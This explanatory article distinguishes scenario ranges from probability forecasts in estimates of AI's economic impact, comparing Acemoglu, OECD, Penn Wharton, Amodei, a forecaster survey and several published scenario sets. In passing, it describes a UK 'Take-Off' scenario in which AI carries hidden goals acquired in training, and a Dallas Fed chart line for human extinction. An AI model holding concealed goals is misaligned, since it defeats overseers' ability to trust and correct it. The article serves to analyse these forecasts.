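# Scenarios and probabilities in forecasts of AI's economic and catastrophic impacts

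## Scenarios, conditional forecasts and probabilities

Economists, government agencies, AI companies and professional forecasters publish estimates of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect output, productivity and jobs over the coming decades, and some also estimate the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Many of these estimates describe what would follow from a set of assumptions, such as rapid adoption by firms, while others give the probability that something will happen. Both kinds often appear as a low and a high number, so readers can easily mistake a range based on assumptions for one that expresses probability.

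Four figures often appear together in discussions of AI and the economy. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), puts AI's contribution to productivity growth at about 0.07 percentage points a year. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, put it at 0.4–1.3 points a year in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy-modelling group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will make US GDP 1.5% larger by 2035. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that unemployment could reach 10–20% within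 one to five years.

The four have too little in common to be read as one range from almost no effect to mass unemployment.

| Figure | Quantity | Period | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: 0.07 points a year | Growth of total factor productivity | Ten years | Upper limit from a model |
| Filippucci and colleagues: 0.4–1.3 points a year | Growth of labour productivity, in the US and UK | Ten years | Lowest and highest of three scenarios |
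| Arnon: 1.5% | Level of productivity and GDP, against a path without AI | By 2035 | Single projection from a model |
| Amodei: 10–20% | Unemployment rate | One to five years from May 2025 | Warning in an interview |

### Putting the estimates in the same units

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In his published article, Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. An earlier draft put the limit at 0.71%. A 2024 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, warned readers that the 0.71% was the total for a decade. The blogger thought 0.71 points every year was plausible, which is ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu also argued that the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, so he lowered the draft's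 figure to under 0.55%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports, from the same research, a GDP gain of 1.1–1.6% over the decade and productivity growth of roughly 0.05% a year.

Labour productivity, the OECD measure, is output per unit of labour. Unlike TFP, it also rises when workers get more capital to work with. Using labour productivity instead of TFP raises the estimate by about half. *Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, reports the same results as 0.25–0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4–0.9 for labour productivity. Filippucci and colleagues restate Acemoglu's estimate as 0.1 point of labour productivity growth, which fits that ratio.

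Arnon's 1.5% is a difference in level. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.15 points of growth a year, but the projected effect rises from 0.01 points in 2025 to 0.18 in 2030, peaks at about 0.2 in 2032, and then declines to a lasting effect of just under 0.04. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists and other forecasters, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compare the 0.04 with the OECD's 0.4–1.3 and call the gap wide. The comparison is unfair because the 0.04 is the effect that remains after firms have finished adopting AI, while the OECD figure is an average over the decade in which they adopt it. For the same decade, Arnon's estimate is a little over 0.2 points of labour productivity growth a year (using the ratio from *Miracle or Myth?*), which is still below the OECD's range but much closer to it. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the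 impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a table from an investment firm, similarly mixes peak rates and ten-year averages in one column.

The differences that remain after conversion come from assumptions. All three productivity estimates are calculated in roughly the same way, by multiplying the share of economic activity that AI affects by the saving on each affected task. Arnon and the OECD economists also multiply by the rate at which firms adopt the technology. Arnon treats 40% of labour income as exposed to AI and assumes that 23% of the exposed tasks will be worth automating. He puts labour savings on those tasks at about 25%, rising to 40% over the coming decades. Acemoglu's exposed share is only 20%, although both economists took their shares from the same scale, by Eloundou and colleagues, which grades tasks by how much of the work a language model could do. Acemoglu leaves out tasks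 of which AI could do 50–90%, while Arnon counts them at a weight of 70%. Much of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from how they interpreted the scale, and no future event will show which interpretation was right.

The OECD's range for AI's contribution to US labour productivity growth, 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, comes from three scenarios. Each assumes that a business using AI gains about 30% on exposed tasks, but they differ in how many businesses use it. Adoption follows the historical path of electricity in the slow scenario, computers and the internet in the medium one, and mobile phones in the fast one, reaching between 30% and about 60% of US firms by 2034. The slow scenario also holds AI at the abilities that language models had in 2023, while the other two add software built on top of those models, so the ends of the range differ in both adoption and capability.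 Over ten years, 0.4 points a year makes labour productivity 4% higher and 1.3 points makes it 14% higher. The OECD gives neither end a probability. The range varies by country and is 0.2–0.8 points for Italy and Japan.

Amodei's figure has no model behind it that could be used to convert it into a probability. In the May 2025 interview, he said "could", gave a window of one to five years, and described a possible world in which the economy grows 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay from January 2026 in which he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. "Will" is firmer than "could", but "disrupt" makes the quantity vaguer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why …*, reports that in May 2026 Amodei argued that when AI takes over 90% of a job, people expand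 the remaining 10%, and that in June he again warned of lasting job losses. US unemployment stood at 4.2% that month, and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, did not expect AI to make it noticeably higher a year later. This is evidence against a rapid rise, but it cannot refute a claim about what could happen by 2030.

Productivity and unemployment forecasts also can't be placed on one scale from mild to severe, because high growth and high unemployment can occur together. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model for Anthropic that projects both. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), a scenario with GDP 8.3% larger by 2030 has unemployment of 4.6%, and one with GDP 32% larger has nearly 12%. In that model, then, Amodei's unemployment rates of 10–20% accompany growth far faster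 than in the OECD's fastest case. Quoting them next to the 0.07 combines figures from different scenarios without saying so.

### The basic terms

A wheat farmer expects about 8 tonnes a hectare in a wet year and about 4 in a dry one. "A wet year" and "a dry year" are *scenarios*, which are described futures or sets of assumptions, with or without a stated probability. IPCC (2023), a workshop report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, calls scenarios "neither predictions nor forecasts" and requires only that their assumptions fit together. Korinek and colleagues take the same view and attach no probabilities to their scenarios. A *scenario spread* is the difference between the outcomes projected under different scenarios, which for the farmer is 4 tonnes a hectare.

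"If the year is dry, about 4 tonnes" is a *conditional forecast*. It can be excellent even if the year turns out wet. To forecast the harvest before knowing the weather, the farmer needs *scenario weights*, the probabilities that someone assigns to the scenarios. If the weights are 70% for wet and 30% for dry, the expected harvest is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 tonnes. This is an *unconditional forecast*, which accounts for every scenario. Karger and colleagues also call it "all-things-considered".

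A *quantile* is the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability. If the farmer thinks a dry-year harvest has a 10% chance of being under 3 tonnes, then 3 tonnes is the 10th percentile. The 50th percentile is the median. A *probability interval* is the range between two quantiles. If the farmer's 90th percentile is 5 tonnes, the 80% interval for a dry year is 3–5 tonnes.

The range of 4–8 tonnes looks similar but means something different. Suppose the median harvest is 4 tonnes in dry years and 8 tonnes in wet years, no dry year yields as much as 8, and no wet year yields as little as 4. Half of the dry years then fall below 4 and half of the wet years rise above 8. The harvest lands inside the range only half the time, whatever the odds of rain, so the range does not show the lowest and highest possible harvests. This calculation can't be done for the OECD's range of 0.4–1.3,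 because the paper gives neither weights nor quantiles.

Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI ability by 2030 and asked the same people for the probability of each, conditional forecasts and unconditional forecasts. On average, economists gave a probability of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects the US economy to grow 3.3% a year over 2025–2029, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 1.2% and 5.5%. The unconditional median is 2.5%. Reporting 3.3% as the economists' overall forecast would be misleading, because it applies only to a scenario they consider unlikely.

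*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events occur. Over twenty harvests, about sixteen should fall inside the farmer's 80% intervals; if only ten do, the intervals are too narrow. The farmer can test dry-year forecasts only in dry years, but there will be more of those. The year 2030 comes once, so at most one of the survey's three sets of conditional forecasts can ever be compared with an outcome. Without an outcome, the best available check is a forecaster's record on other questions, which is why Karger and colleagues included superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate predictions.

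If the local climate is shifting, and rival models put the chance of a dry year anywhere from 10% to 70%, the farmer faces *deep uncertainty*, where experts cannot agree on the models or the probabilities. The two scenarios are still useful, because a seed variety that gives a tolerable crop in both kinds of year is a sensible choice whatever the odds. Climate researchers study decisions of this kind, and *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) covers the place of this work in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Forecasts of AI's economic effect are close to deeply uncertain. Published estimates span orders of magnitude, as Korinek and colleagues note, and many of them use different analytical frameworks.

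### Three sources of spread

Three things widen the range of forecasts: uncertainty about which future will occur, uncertainty about the outcome within that future, and disagreement between forecasters. The farmer doesn't know whether the year will be dry. Even if the rainfall were known in advance, the harvest would vary, because a dry year can also bring hail or wheat rust. The neighbours also disagree: one puts the chance of a dry year at 30%, another at 60%, and a third thinks this soil yields 5 tonnes in a drought. Different information reduces each of these. A better rainfall forecast wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about hail, and the neighbours might settle part of their dispute by comparing yield records.

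Forecasters can agree on a central estimate and still be uncertain about the outcome. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median forecasts of unconditional growth for the years to 2030 lie between 2.4% and 2.5% for every group, from economists to the general public. Yet when the researchers pooled the economists' individual distributions, the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.73% and 4.56%. On other questions, the forecasters disagree widely. For example, the middle half of the AI experts gave slow progress a probability between 16.5% and 60%.

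Pooling also combines disagreement between people with each person's own uncertainty. Under rapid progress, the typical economist's 80% interval for growth runs from 1.2% to 5.5%, while the pooled distribution runs from 1.21% to 6.42%, because some economists expect much faster growth than others. Using variance decomposition, which divides the total variation among its sources, Karger and colleagues attribute most of the experts' long-run disagreement to differing views on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to when it will arrive.

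Once these sources of uncertainty are separated, the four headline figures look less like a range. Acemoglu's and Arnon's figures differ because the forecasters disagree, while the OECD's 0.4–1.3 reflects uncertainty about which future will occur. None of the four forecasts quantifies uncertainty about the outcome within a given future, like the hail in the farmer's case. Arnon urges caution because the model leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on innovation, but does not estimate how far from 1.5% the result might fall.

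A finance ministry that treats a scenario as a forecast can misjudge its budget by hundreds of billions of dollars. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a US scenario in which productivity grows 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the last decade, and the economy stays at full employment. The deficit in 2035 is then 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%, a difference of $750 billion in one year for a $30 trillion economy. Arnon's very preliminary estimate is that AI could cut deficits by $400 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes the official US projections, has AI adding only 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, according to the Washington think tank Third Way. A ministry that plans on a 3.7% deficit is treating one favourable scenario as certain and assuming that the unemployment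 Amodei warns of won't happen. A safety regulator can make the same mistake in either direction. Suppose an assessment finds a 10% chance of a mass-casualty attack if criminals steal a certain AI model, and a 2% chance of the theft. Theft then adds 0.2% to the overall risk. A regulator who ignores the condition and uses the 10% overstates the risk from theft fiftyfold, and one who sees only the 0.2% may never learn that guarding the model against theft would remove nearly all of that risk.

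## What published AI scenario sets say and leave unsaid

To turn a set of scenarios into a forecast, readers need to know how its makers chose the scenarios and how likely they think each one is. Four prominent sets published since June 2025 include little of this information, for different reasons.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios for 2030. The office wrote them with the science department and the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it continues until AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and has hidden goals it picked up by accident in training.

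*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four paths for AI's abilities: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. It adds eight variants, such as Forgetful AI, which handles complex tasks but can't retain what it learns on the job.

Oxford Economics, a British forecasting company, has a baseline scenario and three alternatives: Breakthrough, Disruption and Disappointment. According to the company's *The economic impact of AI*, G7 GDP could be 8% higher by 2060 under Breakthrough and could "fall by 4%" under Disappointment.

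*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a June 2025 article by Wynne and Derr from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, is the oldest of the four scenario sets. It charts four paths for US GDP per person to 2050. One continues the average growth since 1870, about 1.9% a year, and another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. The other two show a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence. In the benign version, GDP per person rises sharply as scarcity ends, and in the other it drops to zero because humans are extinct.

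### Exploratory, predictive and goal-setting scenarios

Researchers who study the future sort scenarios by purpose. An *exploratory* scenario describes what could happen, usually as one of several contrasting stories. A *predictive* scenario describes what forecasters expect to happen, either outright or if some event occurs. For a *goal-setting* scenario, planners start from a future that people want and work back to the steps that would lead there.

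The scenario method grew out of military planning. In the 1950s and 1960s Herman Kahn and others at RAND, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, wrote out how a nuclear war might start and escalate, a subject with no past cases to count. Planners at the oil company Shell brought scenarios into business, and before the 1973 oil shock they had described to managers a future in which producing countries forced up the price. AI scenario writers still borrow from both. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, presents five scenarios in *The future of AI* and names recent RAND and Shell work among its models, along with the pathways that climate researchers use.

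The UK and OECD sets are exploratory. The Government Office for Science wants departments to stress-test policies against its scenarios. Officials ask whether a policy would still work in each scenario and who would lose from it, then look for changes that would help in several scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues ask governments to consider their whole range of scenarios for similar reasons.

Oxford Economics' baseline is a prediction. Santaniello and Moroz (2026), in *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*, expect AI to make the US economy about 3.5% more productive over the next decade. The company offers its alternative scenarios to businesses as a planning aid, and *Which AI future are you planning for* invites clients to use them to challenge their own assumptions. Wynne and Derr show both predictive and illustrative scenarios in one chart, where two lines extend the growth record and two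 illustrate an idea.

Goal-setting work on AI often borrows exploratory scenarios from others. In July 2026 Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, unions and civil society groups, held a workshop on two futures for 2030, Slow and Fast, which draw partly on the OECD's scenarios. Participants worked backwards from better outcomes in each future to what people should start doing in 2026. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* contrasts this with "an abstract debate about probabilities". That's reasonable for choosing goals, but the workshop's results can't be used to estimate how likely fast progress is.

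| Set | What varies | Mutually exclusive? | Covers all possibilities? | Weights | Ranges inside scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement, global cooperation | No | No | None | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Capability | Roughly, by level reached in 2030 | No | None, but experts' expectations point to two scenarios | None, but eight variants |
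| Oxford Economics | Exposed tasks, adoption, effect on jobs | Yes | No | A "central case" without a number | None with the headline figures |
| Wynne and Derr | Growth of GDP per person | Yes | No | In words only | None |

### What changes from one scenario to the next

Hobbs and colleagues vary only AI's capabilities across their scenarios. They score these on nine indicators, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In Progress Stalls, every score stays at its late 2024 level of 2 or 3, while in Progress Accelerates, seven of the nine reach 5. The OECD paper gives no figures for GDP or employment, so any estimate of job losses in its accelerating scenario relies on assumptions from outside the paper.

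The UK scenarios vary six factors at once, each scored from 1 to 5. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, but unemployment is stable in the first and at recession levels in the second. This suggests the office thinks capability alone doesn't determine what happens to jobs. The two scenarios can't be used to identify what does, because the other five scores also differ. Global cooperation, for example, is 5 in the first and 1 in the second. Job displacement is also one of the six inputs. The office set it at 2 in Augmented Growth and 4 in Transformation Economy and then described the consequences, so the scenarios are not evidence that capable AI raises unemployment.

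Oxford Economics allows a cleaner comparison. Its model has three settings: the share of tasks that AI could automate, the share that firms do automate, and whether automation helps workers or replaces them. In the baseline, firms in most advanced economies use AI in 80% of possible applications by 2040. Breakthrough and Disruption have similar productivity gains, but in Disruption displaced workers struggle to find new roles. Santaniello and Moroz project world growth in the 2030s of close to 3% a year under Breakthrough and 2.8% under Disruption, compared with 2.4% in the baseline and about 2.2% under Disappointment. In that model, severe labour disruption lowers world growth by roughly 0.2 percentage points a year because households with less income buy less. This estimate isolates one cause, though it is only as reliable as the model.

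Policy choices hardly vary in any of the four sets. The UK office leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. Each of its scenarios is therefore at most a forecast of what happens if the British government does nothing for four years. Other governments do act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American AI companies merge into a partnership with the US government.

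### When a set can carry probabilities

A set of scenarios can be given weights that add up to 100% only if exactly one of the scenarios must happen. They must be *mutually exclusive*, meaning no two can both occur, and *collectively exhaustive*, meaning they cover every possibility. The farmer's wet and dry years meet both conditions as long as every year counts as one or the other. If the farmer adds "a year with hail" and gives it 10%, the weights total 110%, because hail also falls in wet and dry years. If "wet" means over 700 mm of rain and "dry" means under 500 mm, years with 600 mm belong to no scenario, and an average of the two scenarios leaves out the most ordinary harvests.

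The UK scenarios are, by design, neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. The office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another. For the original 2023 version, analysts combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, then discarded the incoherent combinations, which left 13 of 32. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the other eight were dropped without anyone judging them unlikely. The 2026 update keeps this framework but adds a sixth uncertainty and scores each one on five levels. That allows 15,625 combinations, of which the set describes five. CFG also chose its scenarios partly for being diverse and thought-provoking, so a reader who gives each of five such scenarios a 20% chance has no basis for those numbers.

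The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* comes closer to a set of scenarios whose probabilities could total 100%. It crosses two axes, which the Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) describes as AI advancement and workforce readiness. If someone fixes a dividing line on each axis, every possible 2030 falls into exactly one of the four quadrants. Any probability then applies to the whole quadrant, which contains many different worlds, while the detailed story for that quadrant describes just one of them. Karger and colleagues' survey of economists could collect probabilities totalling 100% because it asked people to divide their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress.

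The OECD's four scenarios could also be made exhaustive with a small change. Hobbs and colleagues say the set is not exhaustive now, and give the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. But they also state how long a software task AI could complete by mid-2030 in each scenario: 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and over a month. With boundaries at one day, ten days and one month, any measured result would fall into one of four ranges.

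The other sets have particular holes:

- Oxford Economics has no pathway in which firms adopt AI slowly and the technology mainly replaces workers, which would combine weak growth with job losses.
- Partnership on AI's workshop had progress slower than today's in one scenario and faster in the other, so neither continued the current rate.
- The Dallas chart jumps from 0.3 points of extra growth to a vertical line. Wynne and Derr took the 0.3 from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that runs to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. After ten years, 0.3 points makes GDP per person about 3% higher, 1.5 points makes it about 16% higher and 3.0 points about a third higher. The median estimate of the chart's own source doesn't appear on it.

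### Weights without numbers

None of the four sets gives a scenario a probability, and two explain why. The Government Office for Science puts likelihood outside its scope, and Hobbs and colleagues consider the future too uncertain. By contrast, *AI Scenarios for Europe*, from the German non-profit appliedAI Institute, includes probability assessments over a three-year horizon and asks readers to comment on them. The four sets without probabilities still contain hints about likelihood in labels and asides.

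Oxford Economics gives the strongest hint about probabilities, because a "central case" is what the company expects. That could mean the most likely path, the median or the average, and the three can differ. In 2060, the world economy is 8% larger than in the central case under Breakthrough and 4% smaller under Disappointment. (The "fall by 4%" is almost certainly a gap from the central case, since the world economy still grows by 2.2% a year under Disappointment.) If each had a 20% chance and the central case had the rest, the average outcome would be 0.2 × 8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8% above the central case. The central case would equal the average only if Disappointment were twice as likely as Breakthrough. Both calculations leave out Disruption, for which the company gives no headline 2060 figure. The company also says its pathways put "bounds" around the answer, but without probabilities a reader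 can't tell how likely the outcome is to fall outside them.

The hints in the UK report are hard to reconcile with its disclaimer. One key finding is that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030", yet in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Another is that AI will become the main source of the UK's productivity growth, which fits poorly with the minimal economic gains in Slow Burn. Each finding is a forecast that lowers the implied odds of one of the report's own scenarios. Users also add their own weights. When the health department adapted the set, it kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and assumed high AI capability from the start. This choice makes sense because the department was asking how the health system would use advanced AI, but it gave slow progress a weight of zero in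 the stress tests.

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, about the level of AI performance they expected in 2030. Their expectations matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range plausible, and for some that range included a stall or superintelligence. This is useful evidence, though the group was small and hand-picked and had low confidence in its predictions. These expectations are also repeated less often than the scenarios. The International AI Safety Report 2026 adopted all four, which the law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes as "four plausible scenarios".

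Wynne and Derr write beside the chart that there is little evidence to "put much weight on either" of the extreme lines and that the 0.3-point scenario is "more reasonable". Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected that neither extreme line comes from a model. He is right, and Wynne and Derr themselves call the lines hypothetical. The chart shows how small a 0.3-point gain would look against 150 years of growth, but it gives every line equal visual weight and doesn't show how likely extinction is. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* named extinction, infinite wealth and 0.3% faster productivity growth in its headline, in that order, and left out the line for unchanged growth.

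### Ranges inside a scenario

All four sets give a single path or story for each scenario, with no probability interval. A RAND study instead produces a spread of outcomes for each of its two scenarios, "Agent World", where AI can act on its own, and "Tool World", where AI remains a set of specialised aids. It uses Monte Carlo simulations of the economy from 2025 to 2045, which run a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. RAND still presents the two worlds as stylised and not as predictions.

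The OECD paper does show how sensitive its figures are. It measures AI progress by the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The starting point is 137 minutes for software tasks, doubling every seven months. Progress Continues keeps that rate, and Progress Stalls allows one last doubling. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates it takes 10% less time. The paper calls the 10%, which nobody can yet measure, "relatively arbitrary". If that figure were 30%, the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027, and if it were 3%, in 2034.

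The paper doubles 741 minutes of scientific reasoning and reports the result as "1 days", so its days have 24 hours. The 24 days under Progress Continues are therefore nearly 600 hours of work, which would take a person working 40 hours a week more than three months.

The same figures make the set easier to check than the other three. Data have already settled part of the uncertainty that the UK office argues more data cannot resolve. The office itself reports that the evaluation group METR found AI could complete 12-hour software tasks, at the same 50% success rate, by February 2026. The Progress Stalls figure for 2030 is 4 hours. The increase from 137 minutes to 12 hours took less than a year, but it takes more than a year under both the Continues and the Accelerates rules. For software, then, a plateau at 2025 levels has been ruled out, and progress has so far been faster than all four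 paths.

The UK's own set has no scenario in which progress stalls, since even its lowest capability score means systems substantially better than today's. The "slow" ends of the two sets therefore describe different futures. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated trends for seven kinds of task, including software. In five of the others, including mathematics and computer use, task length was doubling every 2.5 to 6 months, faster than in software. In driving, the time that self-driving cars can go without human intervention was doubling only about every 20 months.

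## How much uncertainty lies between scenarios and how much within them

The four scenario sets show how much outcomes differ between scenarios, but not how much they might vary within each one. Finding out how capable AI will be would settle most of the economic forecast if most of the uncertainty lies between scenarios. But if most of it lies within them, a forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 would still be unsure how fast the economy would grow.

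From their survey, Karger and colleagues estimate that differences between scenarios account for about 5% of the variance in economists' forecasts of US GDP growth to 2030, and uncertainty within scenarios accounts for the other 95%. The 5% is probably too low, but no correction supported by the survey's data would raise it above 50%.

### The mixture formula and the law of total variance

A *mixture distribution* is the overall distribution that follows from a set of conditional forecasts and their scenario weights:

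f(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + …

Here y is the outcome, f₁ is the distribution of outcomes if scenario 1 occurs, and w₁ is the weight of scenario 1. Drawing from a mixture means picking a scenario at random according to the weights, then picking an outcome from that scenario's distribution.

The farmer's dry-year interval of 3–5 tonnes corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 tonnes, if the harvests follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation in wet years is 1 tonne, the chance of a harvest under 5 tonnes is about 0.1% in a wet year and 90% in a dry one. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 90%, or about 27%.

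Unlike probabilities, quantiles can't be combined by taking a weighted average. The 10th percentile is 6.7 tonnes in wet years and 3 in dry ones, which gives a weighted average of 5.6. Yet the harvest has a 30% chance of falling below 5.6 tonnes. The 10th percentile of the mixture is about 3.7, because nearly all the bad harvests come in dry years. A reader who averages the low ends of several scenario ranges will therefore get a low end that is too high.

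Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The law of total variance splits the variance of a mixture into two parts:

V = [w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂² + …] + [w₁(μ₁ − μ)² + w₂(μ₂ − μ)² + …]

The first bracket, where σ₁² is the variance of outcomes in scenario 1, is the *within-scenario variance*, the average spread that remains once the scenario is known. The second, where μ₁ is the mean outcome in scenario 1 and μ is the overall mean, is the *between-scenario variance*, the part due to not knowing which scenario will occur.

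For the farmer, the within-scenario variance is 0.7 × 1² + 0.3 × 0.8², or about 0.9. The between-scenario variance is 0.7 × (8 − 6.8)² + 0.3 × (4 − 6.8)², or about 3.4. Nearly 80% of the total variance therefore lies between scenarios, so a perfect rain forecast would remove most of the farmer's uncertainty.

With only two scenarios, the between-scenario variance simplifies to w₁w₂(μ₁ − μ₂)². Doubling the gap between the means therefore quadruples it. An unlikely scenario adds little unless its mean is far from the others.

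### Who answered the survey

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. After the researchers removed people who didn't meet their criteria, the sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They also recruited 38 of the 54 superforecasters they invited, and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. It took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

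With such a low response rate, self-selection could be substantial. Of the economists who took part, 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of those invited, and 60% worked in Europe, compared with 41% of those invited. Only two came from the group of well-known economists that includes Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent, which lowered their median growth forecast under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%. Reweighting can't correct for traits the researchers didn't measure, such as an unusual interest in AI.

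The three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not firms use it:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and drafts novels that a mainstream publisher would accept. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a human driver can.
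- **Rapid:** No freelance software engineer outperforms AI, and AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. AI agents run companies as well as highly competent chief executives.

An ability counts only if AI costs no more than a human professional would and is, in most cases, at least as reliable.

For each description, respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose it most often as the best match, not the probability that it would come true in full. This wording avoids the overlaps and gaps of the published scenario sets, because the panel has to choose one of the three even if software advances quickly while robots lag. But it is somewhat vague about what a "rapid" world contains.

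Respondents gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for GDP growth and four other outcomes, both unconditionally and assuming rapid progress. For the slow and moderate scenarios, they gave only a median.

Karger and colleagues then ran seven checks for coherence. They looked, for example, for unconditional forecasts outside the range of a person's three conditional ones, and for growth figures below −2% or above 30%. Only the first of these two problems led to exclusion. Experts and superforecasters could revise flagged answers, but members of the public could not. A further check compared each person's unconditional forecast with the weighted average of their conditional ones, but it flagged a gap only if it exceeded five times the unconditional forecast. Someone who expected 2.5% growth could therefore be off by 12 percentage points without being flagged.

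### The economists' forecasts for 2030

The economists' numbers fit together well all the same. Their median forecasts of annual growth over 2025–2029 are 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Combined with their average scenario weights, this gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%,

which matches the unconditional median.

The median rises by 1.3 percentage points from slow to rapid progress. The pooled unconditional range of 0.73–4.56% is 3.8 points wide, so the three medians span about a third of it.

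To divide the variance into parts between and within scenarios, Karger and colleagues needed a spread for every scenario, but they had none for slow and moderate progress. They merged these two scenarios and calculated the merged scenario's mean and variance by subtraction, using each person's unconditional forecast, forecast under rapid progress and probability of rapid progress.

A hand calculation approximates the result. The weighted average of the slow and moderate medians is 2.33%, which is 0.97 points below the rapid median. The between-scenario variance is 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97², or about 0.11. The pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 1.49 points, so its total variance is 2.23. The between-scenario share is 5.1%, the same as the published figure.

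The variance between scenarios and the variance within them each split into forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. Suppose forecasters give different probabilities p to rapid progress, and D is the gap between the two scenario means. The between-scenario variance is D² times the average of p(1 − p), which reflects each forecaster's own doubt about which scenario will come, plus D² times the variance of p, which reflects disagreement about the odds. The within-scenario variance splits into the spread of each forecaster's conditional forecast and the differences between those forecasts.

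| Forecast | Own uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | Disagreement about the outcome, given the scenario | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, GDP growth to 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, GDP growth 2045–2049 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists, labour force participation in 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
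| AI experts, GDP growth to 2030 | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| AI experts, labour force participation in 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters, GDP growth to 2030 | 83.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The largest source of variance in forecasts of it for 2050 is disagreement between AI experts about how AI would affect work within a given scenario.

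The same method can put most of the variance between scenarios, as it does in an example Karger and colleagues invented with two forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% probability and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. The other gives it 10% and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Both are fairly sure of the growth rate within each scenario. In this example, 89% of the variance lies between scenarios. The real economists' results differ because they think even very capable AI would add only about a percentage point to growth, and because they are unsure of growth in any scenario.

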